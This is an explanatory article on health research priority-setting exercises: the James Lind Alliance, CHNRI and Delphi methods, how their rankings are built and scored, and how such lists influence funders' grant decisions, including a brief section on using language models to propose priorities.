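# Research priority-setting exercises and their effect on funding decisions

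## What a research priority-setting exercise is

A research priority-setting exercise is an organised process in which a group selects or ranks research questions and publishes the resulting priority list. The group may be scientists in one field, a committee working for a government, or patients and the doctors who treat them. Some lists rank ten questions by importance, while others give a longer, unranked set. The practice is best documented in health research, but American astronomers have drawn up ten-year plans for their science since the 1960s, and AI safety researchers publish lists of open problems.

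The people who make such lists usually hope funders will act on them. How funders would do so depends on how they allocate research money without a list.

### How funders normally award money

A researcher who wants money for a project sends a proposal to a funder, such as a government agency, charity or foundation. Under open funding, the researcher chooses the topic. In a themed call, such as a request for proposals, the funder names a topic and invites applications on it. In both cases, the funder usually asks other researchers to judge the quality of the proposals, a process called peer review, and funds the highest-rated ones until the budget runs out.

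Large funders tend to use both routes. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which is publicly funded, had ten programmes in 2021. Researchers could propose their own ideas or answer calls that the NIHR advertised, according to the guidebook of the James Lind Alliance (2021), a British non-profit initiative that helps patients and clinicians set research priorities. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research make a similar split when they report their spending, counting research on government priorities separately from research that investigators initiated, according to *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care*.

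A funder's priorities may have little influence on which projects it chooses. *Ethics and health research priority setting* (Millum, Sandman and Pinxten, 2024) summarises interviews that Kristina Staley and Bec Hanley conducted with 22 British research funders for the James Lind Alliance. Some funders set money aside for their priorities, but the funders mostly chose proposals based on peer reviewers' assessment of scientific quality. None made a proposal's fit with a priority a major or explicit part of the decision.

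This arrangement leaves the choice of question mostly with researchers. A review panel can compare only the proposals it receives. If researchers have no reason to propose work on a question, perhaps because it is unfashionable or hard to publish, it can go unstudied for decades without any panel having rejected a proposal to study it.

People make priority lists to show researchers which questions others need answered and to give funders grounds for opening a call for proposals. In health, the case for these lists began in 1990, when the Commission on Health Research for Development described a "gross mismatch" between the burden of illness, most of it in poor countries, and research spending, most of it on the health problems of rich ones. Critics came to call this the 10/90 gap, because less than 10% of the world's health research money went to conditions affecting 90% of its people. The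 James Lind Alliance argues that companies and universities do not necessarily want the same research as patients and clinicians, so areas important to patients and clinicians are neglected.

An old objection to setting research priorities is that nobody can predict where useful knowledge will come from. Millum and colleagues quote Barry Bloom and others on the sequencing of a mouse leukaemia virus, which years later enabled scientists to recognise HIV as a related retrovirus. No list of priorities for AIDS research could have included that work, because nobody yet knew of AIDS. This is a good reason to keep a lot of money that is not tied to set priorities, but a weaker reason to do without priorities altogether, since the sequencing took place under the US National Cancer Program, which was itself aimed at a particular disease.

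### Explicit and implicit, recommending and deciding

Funders have priorities even if they don't publish any. A funder that says it simply supports the best science still spends more on one disease than on another, and some patients stand to gain more than others from the results. Millum and colleagues call this implicit priority setting. In explicit priority setting, the people involved know that they are dividing up scarce resources and describe their work that way. All priority-setting exercises are explicit, but the lists they produce have to compete with the implicit priorities that shape much of a funder's spending.

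The other distinction is between deciding priorities and recommending them. A funder decides when it approves a grant, and so does a professor on a university salary who spends the summer on one problem rather than another. A patients' group campaigning for research on its condition and a journal inviting papers on "high-priority" topics can only recommend. (Millum and colleagues call these direct and indirect priority setting, respectively.) Most published lists are recommendations, and there is no single body to address them to, because governments, charities, companies, universities and individual researchers each decide part of the world's health research.

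A priority list might also affect which studies go ahead without changing who receives grants, by influencing how people allocate scanner time, trainee posts and the limited number of patients eligible for a trial. These effects are harder to trace than changes in grants.

### Separate and coordinated exercises

Priority-setting exercises vary considerably in how closely they are tied to funders. In a separate exercise, a group works on its own initiative, with no budget attached and no funder committed to following the result. A coordinated exercise covers a whole field, and funders have commissioned or adopted it, usually with a budget or a follow-up review. Many exercises fit neither description exactly, so coordination is better treated as a scale based on who commissioned the list, whether a budget is attached, and whether anyone checks what happened afterwards. The table compares the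 two ends of the scale with a Priority Setting Partnership, an exercise that patients, carers and clinicians run using the James Lind Alliance's method to produce a "Top 10".

| | Separate end | Priority Setting Partnership | Coordinated end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned the list? | Nobody; its makers began it themselves | Usually a charity, patient group or university, working with a shared secretariat | The bodies that control the money |
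| Is a budget attached? | No | None from the Alliance, though a partner may have research money of its own | Yes |
| Does anyone check what followed? | No | The Alliance encourages it but does not require it | Yes, in a planned review |

The three parts do not always go together. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016) describes five exercises that a World Health Organization department commissioned in 2007 and 2008 on the main causes of child deaths, including pneumonia, diarrhoea and preterm birth. Their brief was to find research that could help reduce deaths of children under five in low- and middle-income countries by 2015. But after a list is commissioned, someone still has to find the money to act on it. A Ghanaian-Dutch research programme did have money, and between 2001 and 2008 it paid for 79 studies led by Ghanaian investigators,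 who worked from Ghana's national research priorities.

A priority-setting exercise can be followed up without a commission or a budget. Paediatric Emergency Research UK and Ireland, a network of hospital researchers, published a list of research priorities for its field in 2015, based on its members' questions. The network later returned to the list, and *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that its multi-centre studies had dealt with most of the original priorities. The people who recommended the research were largely those who would carry it out, which is unusual.

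More often, nobody checks what happened after the exercise. A team at the Kirby Institute in Sydney reviewed 91 exercises in low- and middle-income countries and concluded that many had no plan for turning priorities into projects and would often remain "one-time exercises" (reported in Yoshida, 2016, *Approaches, tools and methods used for setting priorities in health research*). Tan, Kumbagere Nagraj and colleagues (2022), in *What do we know about evidence-informed priority setting processes*, propose that countries plan from the start for a follow-up phase and a phase for sustaining the work. They based this advice on 31 earlier reviews, all of which they rated as low or critically low in quality.

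### Why the James Lind Alliance sits in the middle

The Alliance has some means of coordinating its partnerships. They all follow the same published method, an Alliance adviser chairs each steering group, and a secretariat funded by NIHR looks after the whole system. In 2020 the secretariat had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020, *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*).

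NIHR does not normally pay for the partnerships themselves. Almost anyone with a connection to a topic can propose one. The James Lind Alliance's *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership*, a leaflet last revised in April 2023, tells applicants that they must find their own resources, including the adviser's fee. The Alliance has no budget for research on the finished Top 10. It passes each list to NIHR's programmes for consideration, but its guidebook warns that NIHR is unlikely to respond on the basis of the list alone. The steering group then has to find funders and track what they do. When Staley and colleagues looked into this in 2020, they knew of no formal audit of how many Top 10 topics had received research funding.

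Individual partnerships can fall well to either side of this midpoint even when they use the same method, as those on children's cancer and Lyme disease did. After the children's cancer partnership had finished its list, its organisers met representatives of 16 organisations that fund cancer research, and those present agreed to check current grants against the priorities. The Lyme disease partnership had much less support. The long-term form of the illness is contested, and the patient organisation in charge could not recruit any clinical researchers to the steering group.

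### Match and effect

Suppose a group publishes ten priorities for research on hearing loss. Over the next five years, funders pay for 50 projects on hearing loss, and 40 of them fall under one of the ten priorities. In the five years before the list came out, funders also paid for 50 projects, and 40 of those would have fallen under the same priorities. The group might well announce the 80% match after publication as a success, but funders may have carried on as before.

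Match is the degree to which funded projects fall under listed priorities, whatever the cause. Effect is a change in funding that would not have happened without the list. Either can be high when the other is low. Suppose that one of the ten priorities concerned hearing aids in care homes, and that funders paid for no such projects before the list and three after it. Three projects out of 50 is a poor match, but these three are more likely to reflect an effect than the other 37. A scandal in a care home or a new government strategy could also have led funders to support them, so showing an effect requires some idea of what funders would have done without the list.

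The match between funded research and a priority list tends to be high for reasons unrelated to the list's influence. Broadly worded priorities cover almost any project. Existing research can also shape the list. Yoshida notes that, in one popular scoring method, research already under way affects the scores experts give. The children's cancer list shows how far a high match can mislead. In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) sorted 452 British studies under the list's 23 priorities and found that every study fit, yet five of the priorities had attracted no funding. The earliest grants in the sample date from 2020, when the partnership began asking people for questions, so the finished list cannot have prompted them.

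### A short history

The first American astronomy survey appeared in 1964. These surveys, later called decadal surveys, are ten-year plans that the US National Academies draw up at the request of the agencies that pay for telescopes and space missions. They are near the coordinated end of the scale. Health researchers took up the practice later and with less coordination, through many small exercises with many possible funders. The 1990 commission gave them a cause, and over the following decade international committees produced several frameworks for ranking health problems.

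Two methods then shaped much of the current field. The James Lind Alliance dates from 2003 or 2004 (its own documents give 2004, Staley and colleagues give 2003), and its first partnership, on asthma, finished in 2007. In the CHNRI method, a large number of experts score research ideas against stated criteria. The method is named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, which received World Bank money in 2005 to develop a way of setting priorities for research investment, according to the fourth part of *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*. Rudan and Sheikh (2025), in *Ideometrics*, date the method to 2006, while Yoshida gives 2007, when its founding papers began to appear.

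Yoshida also searched PubMed, the main public index of medical papers, for priority-setting exercises from 2001 to 2014 and found 343 publications. Removing irrelevant papers and reviews left 165 exercises, or about 12 a year on average, though the number climbed steadily from 2012 and reached 34 in 2014. Of the 165, 26% used the CHNRI method, 24% the Delphi method (repeated rounds of questionnaires to a panel of experts), and 8% the James Lind Alliance method. Another 19% relied on consultations that their organisers described in little detail. Of the 97 national exercises, 26 were British and 16 American.

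The true number must be higher, since many groups never publish their lists in a journal. An earlier review that Yoshida cites found 230 documents from the World Health Organization's headquarters alone, many of them unpublished. The activity has not slowed since her count ended. The James Lind Alliance has now helped to run more than two hundred partnerships, and *Do We Need Systematic Reviews of Research Priority Setting?* (Nasser, Kumbargere Nagraj and colleagues, 2026) observes that exercises are now numerous enough that reviews of them are multiplying too.

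## How a priority list is made

A group that asks for research questions usually gets far more than it can rank. Its organisers have to merge or discard most of them before anyone votes, and the published list shows little of this process. The most widely used methods also differ in who ranks the questions and how. In a James Lind Alliance partnership, patients and clinicians agree on the ranking together at a meeting. In the CHNRI method, experts score ideas separately without needing to meet. Delphi panellists also answer separately, but they see the group's earlier answers before each new round.

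### The James Lind Alliance's eight steps

Staley and colleagues list eight steps, which begin once a partnership has found the money to run:

1. Form a steering group of patients, carers and clinicians, with an Alliance adviser.
2. Run a survey asking people for questions that research should answer.
3. Sort the responses into a longlist of 40 to 70 questions.
4. Check that research has not already answered them, and use a second survey to cut the longlist to a shortlist of 20 to 30.
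5. Hold a workshop to agree on a Top 10.
6. Publish the shortlist and the Top 10.
7. Work with funders and researchers to influence their decisions.
8. Monitor what the priorities lead to.

The first six steps are well established. The Alliance added the last two later, and they are less developed.

*Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* (Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes how a British partnership set its priorities between 2023 and 2025. In its first survey, the partnership asked which issues research should address to improve the experience of people with a life-limiting illness and those close to them. The team accepted 1,032 responses and found 2,052 separate points in them. The volume varies widely between partnerships. According to the James Lind Alliance guidebook, one on life after stroke received 548 questions from 106 people, and one on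 bipolar disorder received 14,398 from 3,285.

Many responses are personal stories or remarks about care. An information specialist, overseen by the steering group, sets aside anything outside the partnership's scope, groups the rest and writes a summary question for each group. The palliative care team dropped 418 points and turned the other 1,634 into 79 questions.

The guidebook calls this rewriting "interpretative and subjective", and one of its examples shows how much the specialist may have to add. In a partnership on mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos, one bereaved carer praised a family doctor who visited or phoned regularly. Another said that nurses were always available by phone, and a patient was glad that people returned messages. The summary question was whether weekly telephone support during chemotherapy reduces hospital admissions, side effects and anxiety.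 None of the three had mentioned chemotherapy or hospital admissions, or suggested weekly calls.

Researchers like a question to name a group of patients, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, so the specialist adds these details. The steering group must also decide how broad each question should be. Separate questions on coffee, tea and fruit will split the votes of people who care about diet, but a single question on diet may leave researchers unsure which study to propose. The Alliance asks partnerships to publish the original responses beside each summary question so that readers can check the specialist's work.

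The specialist then looks for systematic reviews, which gather and assess the existing studies on a question. A question stays on the list if no reliable, up-to-date review answers it. The palliative care team found 292 relevant reviews, but none fully answered any of its 79 questions. If a review does answer a question, the partnership learns that the answer is not reaching the people who need it. The psoriasis partnership made videos in which health professionals discussed such questions.

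For the second survey, the Alliance suggests asking people to pick their ten most important questions from the longlist. Organisers count the votes of patients and carers separately from those of clinicians, rank the questions within each group, and add each question's two rank positions, so 50 patients have as much influence as 500 clinicians. However, a question one group cares about deeply can drop out because the other group ranked it low. The type 2 diabetes partnership abandoned the combined ranking because patients and clinicians differed so markedly. It built its shortlist from the groups' separate top tens, then added a question that ranked in the top ten among black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents.

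The palliative care team also avoided a combined ranking. It took the 20 questions rated highest by people with personal experience and the 20 rated highest by professionals, which left 24 after duplicates were removed. The team had asked people to rate every question on a four-point scale, because those who tested the survey preferred this to picking ten questions. The guidebook advises against rating scales because the scores tend to be too close together to separate the questions.

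The workshop usually lasts a day and brings together 12 to 30 people. They split into three groups, each led by a neutral adviser, and everyone says which questions matter most and least to them. Each group then arranges cards with the questions on them in order of importance. The organisers combine the three rankings, mix the participants into new groups and have them revise the combined order. Finally, the whole room agrees on the Top 10, by vote if discussion fails. The process is an adapted form of the nominal group technique, which makes people take turns so that nobody dominates. This structure can leave less room to develop and refine ideas, according to *Health research priority setting in selected high income countries* (Bryant, Sanson-Fisher and colleagues, 2014).

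A workshop can change the order of priorities a great deal. In the palliative care survey, a question about people with several health conditions ranked 20th among professionals and 33rd among people with personal experience, but workshop participants ranked it fifth. Only 20 people attended the workshop, compared with 626 who answered the survey. Eleven were health or social care professionals, five were carers, four were bereaved, and none was living with a life-limiting illness.

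The Alliance accepts that different people on a different day could produce a different list. It defends the workshop by arguing that participants hear about experiences other than their own and can change their minds, whereas survey respondents rely on what they already know. The question may have risen to fifth for that reason or because of who happened to attend. A second workshop with other participants would help show which, but the procedure includes only one.

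### The CHNRI method

The CHNRI method ranks research ideas by calculating scores rather than by discussion. Its organisers first define the context: the place, the population, the diseases, how soon the research should produce benefits and how much risk is acceptable. Rudan (2025), who led the method's development, reports in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* that 37 of the first 50 exercises looked ten years ahead. Short horizons tended to favour research on delivering existing treatments, while horizons of 20 or 30 years moved discovery research up the list. The World Health Organization's five exercises on child deaths had a 2015 deadline, and all favoured research on health policy and health systems. Because their horizon was short, their rankings are not evidence that laboratory science matters less over a longer period.

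Next, the organisers invite dozens of experts to propose several ideas each, then merge similar ones and remove duplicates. Experts in the first 50 exercises submitted about 10,000 ideas, of which 4,282 went on to scoring. The experts then judge every remaining idea against a set of criteria. The standard five are:

- **Answerability:** could a study answer the question?
- **Effectiveness:** would the answer lead to a treatment or other measure that works?
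- **Deliverability:** could health services deliver that measure, afford it and keep it going?
- **Burden reduction:** how much of the disease burden could it remove at most?
- **Equity:** would it help to narrow gaps between groups of people?

Scorers answer yes or no for each idea on each criterion. Some exercises also allow an "informed maybe", and scorers can leave a box blank if they don't know enough to judge. The answers become a percentage. Suppose 40 experts judge whether a question is answerable, and 30 say yes, 4 say maybe and 6 say no. Counting each maybe as half a yes, the question scores 32 out of 40, or 80%.

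The research priority score is the mean of the criterion scores. With C₁ to C₅ for the five scores:

Research priority score = (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅) / 5

Organisers can also give each criterion a weight, w, to make some count for more:

Weighted score = (w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + w₅C₅) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅)

The choice of weights can decide which idea wins. Here is an invented example with just two criteria:

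| | Answerability | Burden reduction | Score with equal weights | Score if answerability counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 73.3 |
| Question B | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 65 |

With equal weights, question B leads. If answerability counts double, question A scores (2 × 90 + 40) / 3, or 73.3, and question B scores (2 × 60 + 75) / 3, or 65. The two questions tie when answerability counts for one-sixth more than burden reduction, and question A leads at any higher weight for answerability.

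Rudan sees weighting the criteria as a way for funders, patients and the public to influence a ranking that experts otherwise control. In a national exercise in India, 893 experts scored the ideas and a separate reference group set the weights. Another team asked members of the public to weight 15 possible criteria through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Organisers also affect the result by choosing the criteria, since leaving one out gives it a weight of zero. Only a third of the first 50 exercises kept the original five criteria, and one used 13. After a 2009 meeting with funders, the method's developers proposed adding "attractiveness to funders". The standard five do not cover the cost of the research itself, although some exercises have added low cost as a criterion. Decadal surveys in astronomy also estimate the cost of the large projects they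 rank.

Taking a mean also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a very low score on another. An idea that scores 10 on answerability and 90 on everything else averages 74, so it ranks above an idea that scores 70 throughout, even though hardly any of the experts think a study could answer it. This is an odd way to combine the first four criteria, because they describe a chain of events. A study has to succeed before it can lead to a treatment, and the treatment has to reach patients before it can reduce disease. If one step is very unlikely, high scores on the others don't help much. Funders can guard against this by looking at the separate criterion scores, which CHNRI exercises normally report alongside the mean.

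### The Delphi method

In a Delphi exercise, organisers recruit a panel of experts and send them a questionnaire. In the first round, they often ask for suggestions, which they turn into a list. In the next round, panellists rate the items on the list. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the ratings, without names, and invite them to rate the items again. They repeat this until the answers meet an agreed standard of consensus or a set number of rounds is over.

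Groups often combine Delphi with other methods. Bryant and colleagues describe a London programme to identify research questions on the effectiveness, cost and quality of prescribing. It began with a nominal group of 12 people. A steering group sorted their suggestions into six themes. A larger sample of pharmacists, family doctors and nurses then took part in two Delphi rounds by post.

The method's main attraction is that panellists never have to disagree with a senior colleague face to face. It is also cheap. According to Bryant and colleagues, however, it takes time, panellists drop out between rounds, and it may push people towards a moderate consensus.

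When panellists see the group's ratings and then score again, their final agreement is hard to interpret. Suppose a panellist rates a question nine out of ten, learns that the typical rating was five, and lowers hers to seven. She may have concluded that the others know something she doesn't, or she may not want to be the odd one out, and her new rating would be the same either way. Ratings also draw closer together if people with unusual views tire of the process and leave. CHNRI avoids these problems because experts score once and never see each other's answers, but this also means they can't learn from one another.

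### What a mean score hides

Suppose 40 experts judge two ideas on one criterion. All 40 answer "maybe" for the first idea, while 20 answer "yes" and 20 answer "no" for the second. Both ideas score 50, but a funder would probably want to treat them differently. Half the experts believe in the second idea and none are confident about the first, so a funder that likes risk might prefer the second.

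CHNRI exercises have long reported a measure of agreement to go with the score. The original version used only the share of experts who gave the most common answer, which would be 100% for the first idea and 50% for the second. Peige Song and Yajie Zhu later proposed a measure that takes every answer into account. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of answers is. If p is the share of experts giving each answer, then:

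Agreement = exp(Σ p ln p)

The new measure equals 1 when everyone gives the same answer, 1/2 when the panel splits evenly between two answers and 1/3 when it splits evenly among three. It also distinguishes cases that the older measure, the share of experts giving the most common answer, treats as equal. If 20 experts say yes, 10 say maybe and 10 say no, the older measure is 50%, the same as for an even split between yes and no. The new measure is 0.35 instead of 0.5 because opinion is more scattered.

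Song and Zhu also added confidence intervals. To calculate them, a computer draws many random panels from the experts who took part, recalculates the scores for each panel and reports how much they vary. If the intervals for the third and twelfth ideas overlap heavily, the difference in rank may mean very little. Another technique can identify groups of experts who score alike, such as specialists who favour topics in their own field.

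All of these checks use only participants' answers, so they can't show how other people would have answered. This matters because the experts who score the ideas are usually the ones who proposed them, and they often work in the field that stands to gain. Rudan argues that no individual can have undue influence when dozens of people score independently. Independent scoring does limit the influence of one professor promoting their own project, but it doesn't help if most of the panel has the same interest.

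A score also doesn't show how organisers merged the ideas. If they combine five narrow proposals into one broad one, experts may find it easier to say yes to it, because each can think of the version they like best. Similarly, the James Lind Alliance guidebook warns that workshop participants sometimes suggest merging questions to fit more topics into the Top 10, at the risk of making the questions too vague.

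### How many scorers are enough

Critics of CHNRI exercises often say that another group of experts would have produced a different ranking. Sachiyo Yoshida tested this by simulating the results of completed exercises with larger and larger samples of their scorers. According to Rudan, the ranking usually stopped changing to a statistically significant degree at about 45 to 55 scorers, and adding hundreds more who knew the subject would make no real difference. He reports that an independent group has since found the same in its own exercise.

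Organisers don't need a huge panel. The first 50 exercises had 48 scorers on average, but some of the most prominent had far fewer. The five on child deaths used between 13 and 45, and in the first exercise, in South Africa, six people scored 63 ideas. By the method's own later standard, another panel of six could have ranked those ideas quite differently.

A stable ranking can still be wrong, because averaging many scores cancels out the quirks of individual experts but keeps any error they share. If nearly everyone in a field overrates a fashionable treatment, additional experts will probably overrate it too, and the ranking will stay steady. Yoshida's simulations also drew on people the organisers had already chosen, so they show how many scorers it takes to capture the opinion of that kind of panel. Nurses, patients or researchers in another country may have different opinions.

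Rudan offers some evidence that expert groups are accurate as well as consistent. Yoshida and her supervisors asked about 200 people with the same expertise to answer three sets of ten questions, all with exact numerical answers. The group's average was close to the truth for questions in its own field, less accurate for general knowledge and entirely wrong for questions in another speciality. The average was more accurate when people could skip questions they felt unsure about. Rudan concludes that experts should do the scoring and that funders and the public should influence the result in other ways.

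The experiment supports part of that conclusion, because it gives a good reason to ask specialists whether a study is feasible. But its questions had known answers, and experts may be less reliable at predicting whether an unstudied treatment will work. The experiment also provides no evidence about how much it matters to relieve one symptom rather than another, which is the kind of judgement the James Lind Alliance wants from patients. Rudan himself describes the scores as measuring experts' "collective optimism". Testing whether that optimism is justified would require funding both high-scoring and low-scoring ideas and comparing the results.

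### How thorough most exercises are

Many groups use a looser procedure than any described so far. *Lack of systematicity in research prioritisation processes* (Lund, Tang and colleagues, 2022) examined 12 earlier reviews that together covered 416 health research exercises. It treated four steps as essential: reviewing the literature for gaps, asking the people the research would affect, involving experts, and ranking the results openly. Only one of the 416 exercises used all four.

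The true figure is almost certainly higher. The James Lind Alliance procedure includes all four steps, and about a dozen of the exercises in Yoshida's count used it. Lund and colleagues relied on what the 12 reviews had recorded instead of checking the original reports, and their categories sometimes obscured what an exercise had done. They put the Alliance's method under Delphi and literature reviews, and CHNRI under "no reported method or element". They also chose the four steps themselves, in workshops among themselves as they prepared to set priorities for rehabilitation research. Other researchers might reasonably choose different steps, and a quick exercise in an emergency might reasonably skip one.

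Even so, readers often can't tell how a group arrived at its list, and the low count reflects that problem. *Reporting guideline for priority setting of health research (REPRISE)* (Tong and colleagues, 2019) notes that reports of these exercises vary widely and omit many details. It sets out 31 items that organisers should report. From a report that follows the guideline, a funder can see who took part and what the organisers left out, although a well-documented exercise can still have asked the wrong people.

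### Language models as participants

Some researchers have begun to ask language models such as ChatGPT for priorities. A model can propose ideas, score them against criteria and produce a ranked list within seconds. Rudan thinks researchers can use language models at every step of the CHNRI method.

Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2025), in *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises*, discuss two trials published in 2024. In one, on ageing, the researchers found ChatGPT's priorities compelling but thought people needed to interpret them closely. The other compared ChatGPT's priorities for pandemic preparedness with those from a full CHNRI exercise that had taken months. The researchers called the two lists remarkably similar, though ChatGPT's items were broader and more abstract. Song and Rudan coordinated that exercise, so the more favourable result comes from people who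 develop the CHNRI method. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither trial is strong evidence of how current ones would perform.

The similarity is less impressive than it sounds, because two lists of broad priorities will overlap easily and a model may be repeating earlier lists on the same subject that it learned from. Garry and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter test, in which researchers restrict the model to evidence from before an exercise's publication and see how well it reproduces the result across many topics. They also propose a blind test in which experts receive ten priorities from a model in random order, without knowing their source, then rank them and say whether each belongs on the list.

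Both tests use human judgement as the standard, which limits what they can show. A model that reproduces the experts' list saves time but may repeat their mistakes, and if its list differs, the tests can't show which is better. Running the same model 50 times doesn't solve this, because the answers all come from the same training and aren't equivalent to the views of 50 separate experts.

It is also unclear whose views a model's list represents. Garry and colleagues point out that ChatGPT may draw on a wider range of opinion than any panel, but it leaves out people whose knowledge never reaches the internet. Nobody can draw up a table of the people whose views a language model reflects. The organisers of an ordinary exercise can publish a table of participants, which allows critics to object that it includes too few nurses or nobody from Africa.

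Participants who have argued over priorities together may also feel some commitment to them, while a model's instant list could seem to have no clear basis. For that reason, Garry and colleagues mostly recommend using models as assistants. Organisers could add a model's suggestions to the longlist, to reduce the risk of missing something important, or ask it which priorities matter most in poorer countries and compare its answer with the panel's. Garry and colleagues would let a model work alone only where people have recently completed several exercises on the subject and are already involved.

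## How a list reaches a funding decision

A priority list changes funding only if a funder or an applicant uses it. To find out how this happens with lists from James Lind Alliance partnerships, Kristina Staley and Sally Crowe interviewed 20 people in April and May 2019 who between them knew 25 partnerships. Thirteen had led a partnership, three had taken part as patients, and four (three researchers and a funder) had used finished lists to develop research. Staley and colleagues published the results in 2020. The table lists the routes from list to grant that the interviewees described.

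| Route | Who has to act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The list's owner pays for a study | The charity or agency that ran the exercise | The owner has little or no research money |
| A funder issues a themed call | The funder's staff, then applicants | The call has poor wording or attracts few applicants |
| An open call mentions the list | The funder's staff, then applicants | Researchers apply with something else |
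| Reviewers use the list as a criterion | Members of the review panel | Other criteria outweigh it |
| A funder writes the priorities into its strategy | Senior staff and the board | The strategy is too broad to affect individual grants |
| Researchers cite the list in applications | Applicants | They cite it for studies they had already planned |

### Lists with and without a sponsor

A list influences funding most directly when the charity that runs the partnership also pays for research. Six interviewees had led partnerships for such charities. One said the Top 10 had helped the charity justify setting priorities when it dealt with researchers. The charity's trustees now expected staff to report on progress against the ten questions. Other charities found that a list helped convince donors that a project deserved their money.

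None of these charities had decided to fund only listed priorities. The leader of one university-run partnership said one reason not to do so is that patients and clinicians are unlikely to suggest some basic science questions that could turn out to be crucial.

A list without a sponsor can stall as soon as it is finished. One interviewee had led priority-setting partnerships on eczema and on cellulitis, a skin infection. The Eczema Society supported the eczema list, but cellulitis had no organisation of its own, and too few people were willing to keep promoting its priorities. Because the same person led both partnerships, leadership probably does not explain the difference, though the two conditions differ in other ways.

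A patient organisation, Lyme Disease Action, backed the Lyme disease partnership. Its leader told interviewers that some clinical researchers seemed to feel the partnership "shouldn't even be happening". Seven years later, no British research had addressed any of the partnership's priorities, although some other countries had shown interest. A patient organisation can publicise a question but still needs researchers willing to study it.

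Many partnerships also run out of energy and money just when they need to start approaching funders. Their budgets usually last only until the Top 10 is finished, and people who are good at running a survey may not be good at lobbying. Some partnerships tried to win over outside funders earlier by inviting them to meetings or borrowing their offices. Partnership leaders thought this could begin a relationship but was not enough to influence decisions. They got more from working with funders after the list was finished, for example on the text of a themed funding call.

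### Turning a priority into a study

A funder can't usually pay for a priority as it appears on the list. Someone has to check which parts of it remain unanswered, narrow it to a question that one study could address, and design the study. Many partnerships held workshops with researchers to do this, but few invited patients or carers.

The meaning of a question can change when it reaches funders. One priority from a partnership on young people's mental health was the question of how parenting styles affect the results of treatment. When the partnership's leader discussed it with funders, the funders seemed to think it was about parents' own mental health problems, which researchers had already studied a good deal.

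In another case, a funder formally responded to the list by issuing a call on a charity's priority, but without first speaking to anyone from the partnership. According to the charity's representative, the call was so badly worded that nobody could write a proposal for it, and the money went unspent.

NIHR put out a call for a survey of how the National Health Service was treating continence problems in disabled children. Parents working with one group of applicants pointed out that the survey would miss everything families did for themselves. The group described this gap in its application and won the grant, and two of the parents became co-investigators.

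Such mistakes are most likely when a summary question is broad. The person writing the funding call could avoid some of them by reading the original survey responses.

### Who decides the subject of a themed call

To get a themed call, the makers of a list have to influence a process that happens mostly inside the funder. Cartier, Creatore and colleagues examined this process in *Priority-setting in public health research funding organisations* (2018). They studied five funders: Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, a French public consortium, NIHR's public health programme, the Wellcome Trust and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American charity. They read each funder's documents and interviewed one person there in April 2017.

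All five funders asked researchers for ideas, through advisory boards, meetings or regular contact. Most did not formally involve community groups at this stage. Staff then studied the ideas, often by reviewing existing research and the funder's past grants, and discussed them with researchers, officials or other funders. Each funder made the final choice internally.

Australia's council gave outsiders the clearest way to propose research, an online portal where community groups could suggest topics. A committee rated each topic high, moderate or low on the need for research, the chance of putting the results into practice and the likely outcomes of a call. A second committee recommended topics and budgets to the chief executive, who made the decision. At the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, ideas could come from staff. One department noticed a lack of policy research on children's weight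 and offered $500,000 to add the subject to another programme's call.

NIHR pays for the James Lind Alliance's secretariat, but Cartier and colleagues found no explicit role for the Alliance's lists in NIHR's public health programme, which they thought might be a missed opportunity. This may be partly because most partnerships start from a disease and its treatment, while the programme was looking for research on measures that affect whole populations. Cartier and colleagues also held only one interview at each funder, so they could have missed informal uses of the lists.

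A list would affect only part of most funders' spending, even if it shaped every themed call. Four of the five funders spent most of their research money on projects that researchers had proposed themselves. The fifth, the French consortium, spent all of its roughly $7.6 million a year on its own priorities.

### NIHR's rolling call for Alliance priorities

Another part of NIHR gives the Alliance's lists a direct route to money. Its Health Technology Assessment programme, which funds evaluations of treatments and services, runs a rolling call for studies on priorities from finished partnerships. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)* reproduces a version based on the palliative care Top 10 of 2025. The call features four priorities:

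- helping people to die well at home, including what helps or hinders care there and what skills staff need (priority 3)
- the skills that carers need for this (priority 7)
- meeting the needs of people with several health conditions (priority 5)
- meeting the needs of people who live alone or are isolated (priority 10)

An earlier round had featured the top priority, on care for people with dementia. NIHR has therefore picked five of the Top 10, but not the five highest. Priority 5 had ranked far lower in the survey, so without the workshop it would probably not have been among the priorities that NIHR considered for the call.

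NIHR has also adapted the priorities to its own remit. A researcher could study what hinders care at home by interviewing families and nurses, but the call's suggested topics are mostly evaluations of things a health service might do, such as providing hospice care at home, training staff or managing the medicines of people with several conditions. Applicants may propose other work, but the suggestions show what the programme usually funds.

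A call like this means the priorities have a funder's attention, but researchers still have to apply and reviewers have to rate their applications well. The notice doesn't give the number of applications or awards, and a funder could keep such a call open for years without funding much research.

### When few researchers apply

Some themed calls based on a Top 10 drew a poor response. Interviewees told Staley and colleagues that researchers in the field lacked the skills, the capacity or the will to work on the topic. This is a particular risk for priority lists because exercises often look for questions that researchers have neglected, and few people may be ready to study them.

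Some charities tried to help research on their priorities get started. The MS Society, a British multiple sclerosis charity, worked with research groups to plan a clinical trial, which an American charity eventually funded. Few researchers could take on another charity's prevention priority, so that charity organised an international workshop to recommend next steps. Such preparation costs less than a trial and may do more for a neglected priority than repeating the same call for proposals.

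Funders can also pool their money when several lists include the same problem. Parkinson's UK joined Marie Curie and other charities in a funding call on managing incontinence, which was in each charity's Top 10. A problem that attracts few researchers because it is a small part of one disease may be worth specialising in if it affects people with several diseases.

### Reviewers and applicants

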